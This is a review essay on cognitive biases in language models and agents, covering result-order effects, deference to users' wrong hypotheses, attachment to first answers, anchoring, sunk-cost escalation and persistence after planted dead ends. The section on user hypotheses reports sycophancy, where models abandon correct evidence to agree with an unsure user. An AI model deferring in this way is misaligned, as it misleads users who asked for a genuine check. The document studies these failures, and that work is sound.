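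Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn showed that people can depart from the Bayesian rule by overweighting early evidence (primacy) or late evidence (recency), as *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) recounts. Some language models show primacy. In an experiment in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), the same piece of evidence appeared first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list with nine neutral items. Its position should not have affected the model's stated probability, but the evidence had more influence when it came first in four of the tested configurations, including Qwen3 with and without its reasoning mode.

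When all the evidence is available at the start, a simple remedy is to ask the question several times with the evidence in different orders and average the predictions. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) reports that this helped Qwen2.5-7B about ten times as much as Llama-3.1-8B, measured by the probability each model gave to the correct text. An agent can't easily do the same, because what it reads first also affects what it looks for next.

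### The same search results in a different order

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built a search environment to study this problem. A program generated 1,000 small worlds, each with a question and 19 to 29 documents of typically 17 or 18 words. The people and events are invented, so a model can't know the answers from pretraining. The agent can search by keyword, which returns the titles of up to three documents with a snippet of about nine words from each, or it can open a document in full. Each search or opened document counts towards a fixed limit, and the agent must answer once it reaches that limit. Xiao and Yu tested ten models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. They varied the order of the search results, the user's initial hypothesis and, in an experiment on dead-end histories, the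 record of earlier work.

One question in the result-order experiment was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents supported the right answer, Ines Ashdown, and two supported a wrong one, Maren Morrow. The first search always returned one document for each name and one irrelevant document. Each model was given the question twice, once with Morrow's document first and Ashdown's second, and once with the order reversed. The limit was three tool calls.

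Across 200 such worlds, putting the wrong document first raised the rate of wrong answers in nine of the ten models. The increase ranged from 7.6 percentage points for Z.AI's GLM-5 to 66 points for MiniMax M2.5. It was 26 points for Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, returned so many empty responses that Xiao and Yu could not tell whether the order raised or lowered its rate of wrong answers.

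GLM-5's small increase is not very reassuring, because the model declined to choose in 89% of runs. Xiao and Yu counted an answer as wrong only if the model settled on a wrong answer and its response included the wrong candidate's name. When the wrong document came first and GLM-5 did choose, its answer was nearly always wrong.

The order of the documents affected some models through what they read. With the wrong document first, Opus 5 opened a document supporting the right answer in 58 of 200 runs. It never gave the wrong name in those runs, but did so in 43% of the other 142. GPT-5.6 Sol opened a document supporting the right answer in 193 runs and still gave the wrong name in 69% of them. More reading might therefore help Opus 5 but would probably do little for Sol. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models chose which documents to open, and the runs in which they opened the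 right one may have differed in other ways.

Xiao and Yu also gave the models all five relevant documents in full, without any tools, and varied whether a right or a wrong one came first. In this condition, they detected an order effect only in Qwen3-Next, where it was 7.5 points. Comparing the two conditions can't establish whether searching makes models sensitive to order, because the conditions also differ in other ways. The searching agent saw snippets and had to use part of its budget to read more. In the full-evidence condition, Xiao and Yu shuffled the other four documents separately for each version, so their order could change too.

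The balance of evidence also differed, and this may matter most. Of the five documents, three support Ashdown and two support Morrow, so a model that sees them all and counts will be right in any order. An agent that searches once and opens both relevant documents has used its whole budget and seen one document for each name. If it then picks the first name, it is breaking a tie, which is much less serious than overruling better evidence. In the Stellenbrook world, the wrong name even has the more official source, the symposium's bulletin, while the right one comes from someone's recollections. Declining to choose, as GLM-5 usually did, is arguably the best response. A cleaner comparison would give models the same three documents in full, in both orders and without tools.

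The size of the effect also depended on details of the interface. In two earlier versions of the environment, with different rules for the budget and the first page, the increase for Opus 5 was 7 points in one and 36 in the other. The estimate was still positive for every model in every version. The effect matters in practice even if each agent is only breaking ties, because real agents also have budgets, and anyone who can influence a search ranking could influence their answers.

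### A wrong hypothesis from the user

The next experiment gave the agent a hypothesis before it searched. For example, a user might ask who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. In one version, the user added that they believed it was Maren Corvane but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check. Three documents, presented as first-hand records from the time, supported the real author, while three later records supported Corvane, the wrong answer. The agent could make eight tool calls.

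The table compares runs with the wrong hypothesis to runs with none. Opposing evidence means documents that support the right answer. The middle columns show how much less often the agent found such a document in its search results and opened one. The last column shows how often the agent still gave the user's wrong answer after opening one. Xiao and Yu excluded Fable 5 because it had missing responses.

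| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Found opposing evidence less often (points) | Opened it less often (points) | Wrong even after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% |
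| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0% |

The two GPT-5.6 models went wrong in their searches. Luna put the suggested name in 79% of its queries, against 14% when the user suggested no name. The search tool matches words, so a query containing "Maren Corvane" mostly returns documents that support her. Luna's search results included opposing evidence in only about a fifth of runs, and its final answers were mostly reasonable given what it had found. Luna may have favoured the suggested name, or it may have taken the request to check a name too literally.

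Qwen3-Next usually found the opposing evidence but often left it unopened. MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 opened it about as often as they did without a hypothesis, or slightly less often, but still gave more wrong answers. In runs where MiniMax opened opposing evidence, the hypothesis roughly doubled the rate of wrong names, which was 23% without one.

A user's belief is some evidence, so a model may reasonably give it some weight. But a loss of 40 points is hard to defend when the user was unsure and asked for a check. The loss may come from models deferring to users whether the users are right or wrong, since correct suggestions raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points. Researchers call such excessive deference sycophancy.

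Having the model produce the hypothesis itself could separate deference from confirmation bias. Xiao and Yu tried this and found small, inconsistent effects. Only one, an improvement in GLM-5, was statistically significant. However, a model has no basis for guessing the author of a fictional book, so its guess will rarely match the name that the misleading documents support. This version therefore hardly tests whether a model keeps a plausible but wrong idea of its own.

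Xiao and Yu then added an instruction to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis. It raised accuracy by 40 points for Sol, recovering nearly all the accuracy lost to the wrong hypothesis, and by 30 points for Luna and 23 for Qwen3-Next. MiniMax opened opposing evidence 7 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. A milder instruction, to open at least one source for each candidate, helped Sol and Luna about half as much and made MiniMax 12.5 points less accurate.

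GLM-5 gained 30.1 points from the first instruction, more than the 21.2 it had lost to the wrong hypothesis, yet it opened opposing evidence hardly any more often. The instruction must therefore have done more than undo the user's influence. For example, it may have made the model weigh the documents more carefully. Xiao and Yu tested the instructions only alongside a wrong hypothesis, so their data can't show whether the same words would have helped as much without one.

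### Seeing one's own first answer

Researchers can delete a language model's first answer from its context to measure how much seeing that answer affects its second judgement. This effect is difficult to measure in people because they cannot forget an answer on demand. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this method in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, testing several models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 12B. A version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

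The researchers asked a model for the latitude of a city, such as Ban Pa Sak, and offered two options, 16.8 and 25.3. The model picked one, and the researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options. They then asked again. In some runs the model could see its first answer, and in others they had replaced it with "xx". The second prompt could also include advice from another model, with a stated accuracy from 50% (chance) to 100%. The researchers had invented this adviser, so they could choose whether its advice matched the model's first answer.

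Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its first answer in 32.5% of runs when that answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. With the answer visible and no advice, Gemma never changed it. Some of the changes when the answer was hidden are noise, since an unsure model can pick differently on a second try. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its average confidence barely moved when the answer was hidden and there was no advice. The rise is an error, because the model's own answer gave it no new information about the city.

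Kumaran and colleagues tested several explanations for the model's bias toward keeping a visible first answer. If the model merely copied the visible answer, it would also keep answers that were plainly wrong. They asked it which of two numbers was even and always displayed the wrong number as its first answer. The model changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they displayed its real answer. They also tested whether the model favors text in the context over knowledge from pretraining. When they invented cities and put all the latitudes in the prompt, the bias was about as large as before.

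The bias vanished when the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model. The answering model changed that answer in 33.2% of runs when the answer was visible and 31.3% when hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model sticks to an answer because the answer is its own. This is probably right, but the new prompt also included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which is a reason to ignore its answer. The original prompt had no such warning about the model's own answer.

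### Overreacting to disagreement

The same models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. If a model has confidence *p* in its answer and an independent adviser with accuracy *a* picks the other option, its new confidence should be

*p*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

If a model's confidence is 0.8 and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, this gives a new confidence of 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.63, so the model should keep its answer. But when Gemma's first answer was hidden, its confidence fell on average by 2.58 times the proper amount. A fall that large would take it from 0.8 to about 0.37, and it would switch answers. When the adviser agreed, Gemma's confidence rose by only 1.1 times the proper amount.

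Under the formula, a model should switch answers only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's own confidence. Gemma switched far too readily. When the adviser was right 60% of the time, Gemma changed its answer more than half the time unless its confidence was above 0.92. Even when the adviser was right only 50% of the time, the threshold was 0.77 instead of 0.5.

A model can be both stubborn and prone to overreaction because different parts of the context cause the two errors. Seeing its own answer raises its confidence in that answer, and contrary advice lowers it too much. In Gemma 3 12B the two errors partly cancelled out, so when it saw both its answer and opposing advice, its final confidence was on average only 0.09 too high. The advice had the stronger effect on GPT-4o, which changed its answer 83.8% of the time after opposing advice, even when it could see its original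 answer.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the overreaction comes from training on human preferences, which can reward deference. But they see a problem with this explanation, since a model that was only deferential should overweight agreement too. The prompt may explain some of the asymmetry, because people don't usually pass on a second opinion and add that you can change your answer unless they think you may be wrong.

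*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to make agents less likely to give in too easily when users disagree. The agent writes down its claims, the checks behind them and its confidence in each before it reads the user's reply. But these notes stay in the context, and seeing its own earlier answer tends to make a model more confident in it, so the method could also make the agent more likely to stick with a wrong answer.

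### Attachment in other models

Kumaran and colleagues also found that Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview, all now old models, tended to keep an earlier answer when they could see it. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, changed its answer in 42.6% of runs when the answer was hidden and 18.1% when it was visible. Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, found signs that the bias is weaker in larger models and stronger when an agent believes it is in control.

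Later studies support the finding with different methods. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models a question and an answer and asked how confident they were that the answer was correct. The same answer appeared either in the model's own turn or in the user's. Confidence was on average 16 to 27 points higher when it was in the model's turn, depending on how the researchers asked. This suggests a simple fix, which is to show a model its own answer as if the user had written it. Doing so made the models' confidence more accurate.

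*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contains the closest test on commercial models from 2026. It measures how often a model accepts a statement that contradicts its earlier answer. When the prompt only mentioned the earlier answer, Claude accepted the contradicting statement 94% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. When the answer was in a real earlier turn of the conversation, the rates fell to 85% and 84%. The test does not replicate the show-or-hide experiment, but its results point in the same direction. Experiments that only tell a model what it decided earlier may therefore underestimate its attachment to that decision, at least in these two models.

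A model's first answer can affect its answer to a different question. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Marcus Armstrong (2026) put "Yes" or "No" in a model's own turn as its answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport. He then measured how this changed the probability of "Yes" to another question, such as whether chess is mainly a hobby. He tested 3,600 pairs of questions in 22 open-weight models and found that a first "Yes" could make a second "Yes" more or less likely, depending on the pair.

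Armstrong traced most of the effect to a single direction in each model's internal state, meaning one weighted combination of the numbers the model computes. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the effect in every model, while removing a random direction left most of it. The direction is the same for questions about activities, foods, animals and social groups, so the signal seems quite general.

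Such consistency may be reasonable in the main version of this experiment. The prompt asked the model to answer as a randomly chosen adult taking an opinion survey, and a person's first answer is evidence about their other opinions. Armstrong therefore also tested the models as ordinary assistants, where consistency is harder to justify because the experimenter chose the first answer.

### First offers in a negotiation

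In a negotiation, the first number is also a move by the other side. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, had one language model sell a camera to another. The seller opened at $550 or $520, or the buyer made the first offer. These were the average final prices:

| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
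| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

A higher opening price led to a higher final price for all three buyers, with anchoring indices of 0.42, 0.49 and 0.18. The two Pro models did better when they opened than when the seller did, but Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse.

The buyers may have been rational, since a high opening price is some evidence that the seller values the camera highly or will bargain hard. Some of the effect could also come from the seller, which has its own first offer in its context and may concede less after opening at $550. All three buyers are old models, and Oh and colleagues did not repeat this test on the newer models in their study.

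The same study also found a buyer that did not stick closely enough to its earlier offers. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini offered $480, dropped to $475 and then $450, and later returned to $480. People usually move towards the other side's price as they bargain, and a seller has little reason to take a buyer's offers seriously when they go down and then back up.

### When earlier work helps

Earlier work in the context can also help agents break a habit. In *When Context Hurts*, Vigraham (2026) asked teams of five Claude Sonnet 4 agents to design software for ten tasks. Some teams started from nothing, while others received material from an earlier team's work on the same task, such as its discussion, code or list of rejected options. Vigraham ran each combination of task and material 20 times and measured the share of the task's known design choices that each team discussed.

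One task involved a rate limiter, which restricts how many requests a user can send to a service. Teams without any material discussed 3% of the choices and nearly always went straight to the standard solution. Teams with the earlier team's discussion discussed 59%, and teams with its list of rejected options discussed 70%. Another task involved a Kubernetes operator, a program that automates the running of other software across many machines. On that task, the earlier discussion reduced the share of choices discussed from 48% to 26%.

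Vigraham also gave some teams an irrelevant technical document. The document raised coverage on the rate limiter to 39%, so about half of the improvement there did not depend on relevant content. On the Kubernetes task it made almost no difference, which suggests that the content of the earlier discussion, not just its length, had narrowed the later team's thinking.

Vigraham explains the results by how widely a team explores on its own, arguing that material helps teams that would otherwise settle on a default and hurts teams that would already consider alternatives. Across the ten tasks, the correlation between coverage without material and the largest improvement from any material was −0.82. But most of this comes from the rate limiter task, and without it the correlation in Vigraham's figures is only about −0.23. When Vigraham made teams explore less by prescribing a solution in the prompt,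 the earlier team's material also did not restore the lost coverage.

Lower coverage is also not clearly worse. Vigraham measured what the teams discussed but did not test the quality of their designs. A team that reads a good discussion of a choice may sensibly skip that choice and spend its effort elsewhere, which would count as harm under this measure.

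## Whether money already spent changes a model's investment decision

An agent that sticks with its first answer might also stick with a plan that has already cost money. Researchers have mostly tested this with vignettes that describe past spending and ask for one decision. The model has not spent any money or done any of the work itself, so its context lacks the long record that a real agent would have.

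### Its own choice or a predecessor's

Barkett and colleagues ran 6,500 trials on o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. In the first 2,000, which followed Staw's experiment, the model split $20m between two divisions after it or a predecessor had given one of them $10m. The table shows how much of the $20m went to the division that had received the $10m, alongside the figures for people from Dhanda and colleagues' replication.

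| Who chose first | Results since then | o4-mini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker | Bad | $4.65m | $8.41m |
| A predecessor | Bad | $5.18m | $6.99m |
| The decision-maker | Good | $14.41m | $11.49m |
| A predecessor | Good | $14.19m | $9.02m |

After bad results, people gave more to a division they had chosen themselves, while o4-mini gave slightly less. When the first choice was its own, the model gave $9.76m more after good results than after bad ones, about three times the $3.08m difference for people.

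Barkett and colleagues call this "rational divestment". Taking money away from a declining division is the opposite of escalation, but it is not clearly rational. Armstrong and colleagues' objection to Staw's experiment also applies here. Readers can't work out from the case materials what the next dollar would earn in either division, so $4.65m could be too little or too much.

The gap between $4.65m and $5.18m could also have other explanations. Only the model that had made the first choice was told that its job depended on sound judgement, which may have made it more likely to cut a loss. The other model was told that the company had hired it because management was unhappy with the previous leadership, which is a reason to distrust the predecessor's choice. Either message could have moved the allocation by half a million dollars, so the experiment doesn't show that o4-mini has a reverse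 bias. The result does make a strong bias towards its own choices unlikely in this scenario, unless the warning about its job offset it.

In another 2,000 trials, the model acted as an adviser. A vice-president had put the first $10m into one division and now proposed either to put the next $20m there as well or to move it to the other division. Barkett and colleagues report that the model supported escalation in 520 of these trials (26%). But in 492 of the 520, the vice-president had proposed moving the money, and the paper itself describes the model's answers as support for that move. Counted that way, the model backed reinvestment in only 28 of 1,000 trials, all of them after good results, when reinvesting makes the most sense.

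Even with that correction, the figures are strange. After good results, the adviser backed taking money away from the recovering division 85.8% of the time, although in the first experiment the model gave such a division more than 70% of the money. After bad results, it backed moving the money only 12.6% of the time. If the figures actually counted answers that favoured the original division, only three of the four rates would fit the first experiment. The adviser study is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

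### Two models together, and a persona with a stake

Barkett and colleagues did find heavy escalation in two other settings. In one, two models exchanged three rounds of messages about the $20m, always after their own first choice had gone badly. They escalated in 249 of 251 trials (99.2%) when the prompt described them as peers who would decide jointly, and in 115 of 249 (46.2%) when one model decided and the other only advised.

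The figures reported for this result are inconsistent. The results table lists the average share of the money that went to the consumer products division as 0.992 for peers and 0.462 for the other pairs, identical to the escalation rates. Those two averages would make the overall average 0.728, but Barkett and colleagues report 0.487. Their figures for the spread of the shares and the average gap between the divisions are consistent with 0.487. The escalation rates are therefore probably in the wrong column, and the true averages for the two kinds of pair are missing. Without them, readers can't tell how much money the failing division received.

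A second discrepancy is potentially worse. Barkett and colleagues write that about 68 escalations would be expected in each condition if the relationship between the models made no difference. But with 364 escalations in 500 trials, the expected number is about 182, and 68 is the expected number of trials without escalation. This may be a slip in one sentence, but swapped labels would produce the same number and would mean that the peers almost never escalated. The raw data could show which explanation is correct.

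Even if the rates are right, they can't be attributed to past spending, because every pair had made the first investment and seen it fail. Perhaps two peers persuade each other that a struggling division needs research money most. A comparison with pairs that had inherited the investment, or had made none, would show whether the history mattered.

In the last 2,000 trials, the model played a vice-president of finance who had championed one division for over two decades. That division was declining while another was improving. The vice-president held stock options tied to the declining division, feared for their job and reputation, was getting divorced and had a child's college fees to pay. The prompt asked the model to weigh the decision as a leader confronting sunk costs, among other things. On average, the model gave the declining division 68.95% of a $50m budget, and in 97.45% of trials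 it gave that division at least 60%.

This study has no matched condition without the past investment. Barkett and colleagues instead compare the result with an even split, which isn't what a person in that position would choose if the past didn't matter. The vice-president's stock options and the threat to their reputation each give them a reason to favour the division, and a forward-looking decision-maker should count these future gains and losses. The choice may therefore benefit the character even if it harms the company. A model asked to play such a character may also simply be playing it well.

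The trials are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because at least half of them produced one of two exact answers. The lower quartile and the median were both 64.61%, and the upper quartile and the maximum were both 83.60%. A better experiment would vary the vice-president's history and options separately. Some vice-presidents would have championed the division and others would have arrived last month, and half of each group would hold options in the declining division and half in the other one.

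### Changing only the spending

None of these four studies varied the amount already spent. The company had invested $10m in every version of the first three, and the vice-president had backed the failing division in every version of the fourth. The studies test the effects of ownership, discussion and role-play. Saying that a predecessor made the investment doesn't remove the sunk cost, since people may invest more because of what others have spent, a possibility that *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* examines. Testing the effect of past spending requires comparing a story that mentions it with the same story without it.

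Bose tested this with gpt-oss-120B as part of PsyAgentBench, using both textbook business stories and invented projects. The sunk-cost effect is the share of answers that continue the project when the story mentions earlier investment, minus the share when it doesn't. Bose uses about 0.35 as the human figure. Across twelve combinations of story type, persona and label, the model's effect was exactly zero in nine and at most 0.019 in size in the other three. With 160 answers per cell, these three differences amount to one, two and three answers, and in two of them the model continued less often when the story mentioned earlier investment.

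The stories made the decision easy, which weakens what looks like a very clean null result. They stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. If the model almost never continues in either version, a modest effect of past spending would not be detectable.

Bose's tables give only the differences between the two versions, but nine of the twelve differences are exactly zero. If the model had continued 30% of the time in both versions, two sets of 160 independent answers would contain the same number of continuations only about one time in twenty, and nine exact matches out of twelve would be almost impossible. The model must have given nearly the same answer every time, presumably to abandon, since the stories favoured abandoning.

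The model still behaved differently from people. In Arkes and Blumer's story about a plane that radar cannot detect, most people spent the remaining money even though a rival's plane was already better. Past spending can apparently lead people to continue despite a fairly plain argument for stopping, but it did not have that effect on gpt-oss-120B. Bose's experiment can't show how the model would decide when the prospects were close. To test that, an experimenter would need to adjust the stories until the model continued about half the time with no past spending, and then add the past spending.

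Naming the sunk-cost experiment in the prompt made no difference, although naming Asch's experiment had made the same model follow the group. Bose suggests that the feelings behind the sunk-cost effect in people, such as pride and anticipated regret, may have no counterpart in this kind of test, but says the experiment can't establish this. A more mundane explanation is that the stories contained the answer.

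Studies that test several biases at once have also mostly found little sunk-cost effect. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Pagliaro, 2026) tested eleven biases in eight models with paired prompts. According to Bose, the sunk-cost effects were weak to negligible in all eight. Pagliaro also separated the uncertainty due to random variation between answers from the uncertainty due to prompt wording, and wording was the larger source for most of the biases. Many effects were significant when the analysis counted individual answers but not when it compared prompt wordings. Null results are also uncertain, because a different wording might reveal an effect. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (He and Liu, 2025) found that six biases were prevalent but that sunk costs had minimal impact.

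*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* offers contrary evidence. It generated 1,000 tests for each of 30 biases, spread over 200 management scenarios, and found every bias in at least some of the 20 models tested, all from 2024 or earlier. But its escalation test varies who made the earlier decision, so it doesn't isolate the effect of money already spent.

The human figure of 0.35 is only a rough benchmark. *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* (2025) tested well-known sunk-cost stories on 395 people to see whether the stories measure the same thing, and found that their reliability was low. Someone who shows the sunk-cost effect in one story may not show it in another. A model's failure to match the human average on one story is therefore weak evidence that it differs from people in general.

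### A model that returns probabilities

Counting choices misses any effect of past spending that is too weak to change them. Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, can make such an effect visible. It writes no text. Software sends it a description of a situation and a question with a fixed set of answers, and it returns a probability for each answer. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reports that TypeSafe describes Jev as "neither small nor an LLM" and has not published its architecture, so results from Jev may not carry over to language models. But developers already use it in agents. In some of the early studies that the paper reviews, Jev or a similar model picks an agent's next step, manages its memory or decides which coding model should take a task.

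TypeSafe trains Jev to be calibrated, meaning that answers it gives a probability of 80% should be right about 80% of the time. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) tested Jev on 37 datasets and found the probabilities for its choices well calibrated.

In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev one of Arkes and Blumer's sunk-cost stories and an edited version of it. They varied whether each story included past investment and whether "Yes" or "No" was listed first. Jev rejected the investment in all 2,000 responses, 250 for each combination.

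Past spending still raised the average probability of investing. In the original story, it rose from 1.00% without past spending to 7.12% when "No" came first and 5.92% when "Yes" came first. In the edited story, it rose from 0.00% to 9.16% and 9.39%, respectively. A study that recorded only the choices would have found no effect at all, as Bose's did.

The lack of probabilities in Bose doesn't fully explain its null result, though. Software draws a language model's answer at random according to the model's probabilities, so a 6% to 9% chance of continuing should have produced at least a few continuations in every 160 answers, but Bose found almost none. If past spending raised gpt-oss-120B's chance of continuing at all, the increase was smaller than in Jev.

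Part of Jev's shift may also have been sensible. Imperatrice and colleagues don't specify which of Arkes and Blumer's stories they used. If it was the plane story, only the version with past spending offers a nearly complete project, and a model that gives such a project a slightly better chance isn't necessarily making a mistake.

### When a shift in probability matters

Jev's choice is the answer with the highest probability. With two answers, the choice changes only when a probability crosses 50%, so a rise from 1% to 7% does not change it. If a person reads only the choice, the rise does no harm.

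Software often uses the probability as well as the preferred answer. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that handles a request automatically when the probability is at least 80% and otherwise passes it to a person. If an irrelevant detail lowers the probability from 83% to 77%, the system passes the request to a person even though the preferred answer is the same.

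The sunk-cost result could matter in the same way. Suppose a company's software cancels a project automatically when Jev's probability of rejecting it is at least 95%, and sends other cases to a manager. For the original story, that probability is 99% without past spending and about 93% with it. The software would cancel the project if no money had been spent, but otherwise it would send a hopeless project to a manager, whom past spending may well influence more than it influences Jev.

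A small shift could also matter when a company with limited funds ranks its projects by the probability that each deserves more money. A project raised to 7% by past spending would then rank above a slightly better new one at 5%. *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for models like Jev, also mentions software that uses the probabilities to set prices, where even a small shift would directly change the price.

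How much past spending would matter in a close decision depends on what kind of shift this is. It could add a fixed number of percentage points, in which case a project at 50% would rise to about 56%. Or it could multiply the odds, which are the probability of investing divided by the probability of not investing:

odds without past spending = 0.01 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.010

odds with past spending = 0.0712 ÷ 0.9288 ≈ 0.077

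That multiplies the odds by about 7.6. The same multiplication would take a project from 50% (odds of 1) to about 88% (7.6 ÷ 8.6), so an effect that looks small in an easy decision would be large in a close one.

There is some reason to take the second possibility seriously. Many models calculate a score for each answer and then convert the scores into probabilities, and adding a fixed amount to one answer's score multiplies its odds by a fixed factor. Tang and Zheng describe several open models of Jev's kind that work like this, but Jev's method is secret. The factor of 7.6 is very rough because Jev gives its probabilities in whole percentage points. A true starting value anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5% would appear as 1%, so the factor could be as low as 5 or as high as 15. Nobody has yet run the test on a project that Jev would otherwise find worth considering.

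Other results in the study suggest caution about any finding from two stories. Presenting outcomes as losses instead of gains raised the probability of the risky option by 34 points in the original version of one task but lowered it by 11 points in the edited version. Past spending at least had an effect in the same direction in both of its stories. Irrelevant details also changed Jev's judgements in other tasks. When a line about two dice preceded a shoplifting case, raising their total from 3 to 9 lengthened the average sentence by 0.30 months, compared with 2.53 months in the experiment on legal professionals that inspired the task.

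Jev's steady refusals may not generalise either. On a famous probability problem, it chose the right answer in all 500 responses, but on an edited version it chose the wrong answer in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95%. Imperatrice and colleagues then wrote 30 more versions of the problem, and Jev was always right on eleven and always wrong on nine. They did not do the same for the sunk-cost story. They do cite *Do LLMs keep mental accounts?* (Zhen-Song Chen and colleagues, 2026), which found that the strength and direction of sunk-cost effects in language models varied with the model and the conditions.

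## Whether failed work in the record keeps an agent on the same path

A sentence about past spending made no difference to gpt-oss-120B in Bose's vignettes, but a record of the failed work might keep an agent on the same path.

### Planting a dead end

Xiao and Yu tested this in their search environment of invented documents. One question asks which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents lead to the answer. The curator came from the Halcyon Observatory's delegation, Dagny Hollman led it, Hollman left the observatory in 1951 to start an organisation in Harrowgate, and that organisation was Cobalt Laboratories. Another trail leads from the event's organising committee through Ilsa Kalvane to Meridian Analytics, which is unrelated to the answer.

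Before the agent began, Xiao and Yu added up to ten searches along the committee trail to its context. They wrote these searches in the format of the agent's own tool calls, included the results the search tool would have returned, and told the agent to continue from where it had left off. The planted searches did not count against the agent's twelve tool calls.

In other runs, the agent started with no history or with a neutral one. The neutral history also had ten searches, but they were for unrelated people and companies, and its length was within 5% of the dead-end history's. Xiao and Yu counted a run as switching if at least one of the agent's own searches returned mostly documents from the right trail. Let *p*0, *p*N and *p*D be the shares of runs that switched after no history, the neutral history and the dead-end history. Then

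*p*0 − *p*D = (*p*0 − *p*N) + (*p*N − *p*D)

The term *p*0 − *p*N is the effect of having a long history of any kind, and *p*N − *p*D is the extra effect of the dead end. Qwen3-Next switched in 100% of runs with no history, 87% with the neutral history and 23.5% with the dead-end history:

76.5 points = 13 points + 63.5 points

So length explains about a sixth of the drop. Two planted searches were already enough to reduce Qwen3-Next's switching a great deal.

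The other models were much less affected. All of them switched every time after the neutral history. The dead end reduced switching by 3.6 to 17.4 points in seven models and had no effect on MiniMax M2.5. Xiao and Yu could not run this test on Claude Fable 5, because its safety layer blocks fabricated tool histories.

### Persisting or just stopping

A run that doesn't switch doesn't necessarily persist. If the agent reads the planted history and immediately answers "Meridian Analytics", it has not switched, but it has also taken no further steps on the dead end.

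The planted work may also not count as failed. The history contains searches but no opened documents, and it includes no explicit sign that the committee is a dead end. Someone looking for an event's curator might sensibly start with its organising committee, so an agent that continues this search a little further could be pursuing a plausible lead rather than refusing to give up on a bad one.

Xiao and Yu also ran a version in which the agents produced their own dead ends. The search tool favoured the wrong trail for the first five searches and then worked normally. Many runs ended before the sixth search, so the agents in those runs never had a fair chance to switch. The table compares this version with the planted histories.

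| Model | Switching lost to the planted dead end (points) | Own dead end: reached a sixth search | Switched, if it reached one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 63.5 | 12.5% | 96.0% |
| GLM-5 | 17.4 | 24.4% | 79.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0 | 99.5% | 85.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.0 | 62.5% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5 | 21.5% | 79.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7 | 38.8% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 | 58.5% | 85.5% |
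| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.6 | 58.5% | 81.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.0 | 83.0% | 99.4% |

In this version, only 25 of Qwen3-Next's 200 runs reached a sixth search, but 24 of those switched. Its main problem was stopping early, and the same could be true of many of its runs with the planted history. Opus 5 is a better candidate for real persistence because it nearly always kept searching, yet about 15% of its runs never found the right trail, much as with the planted history. But this version had no neutral comparison, and the runs that lasted long enough to count may differ from the others in other ways.

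### Whose dead end it was

Staw explains escalation in people as self-justification, in which they put more into a failing plan to show that they were right to choose it. If agents did something similar, their own failed work should keep them on the same path more than somebody else's would.

Xiao and Yu tested this by rewriting the planted searches as a list of notes, which they introduced either as the agent's own work so far or as the work of a previous assistant. The introduction made little difference to how often agents switched in nearly every model, and no difference was statistically significant. The largest was in Qwen3-Next, which switched 8 points less often when the work was attributed to a previous assistant, whereas self-justification predicts more switching in that case.

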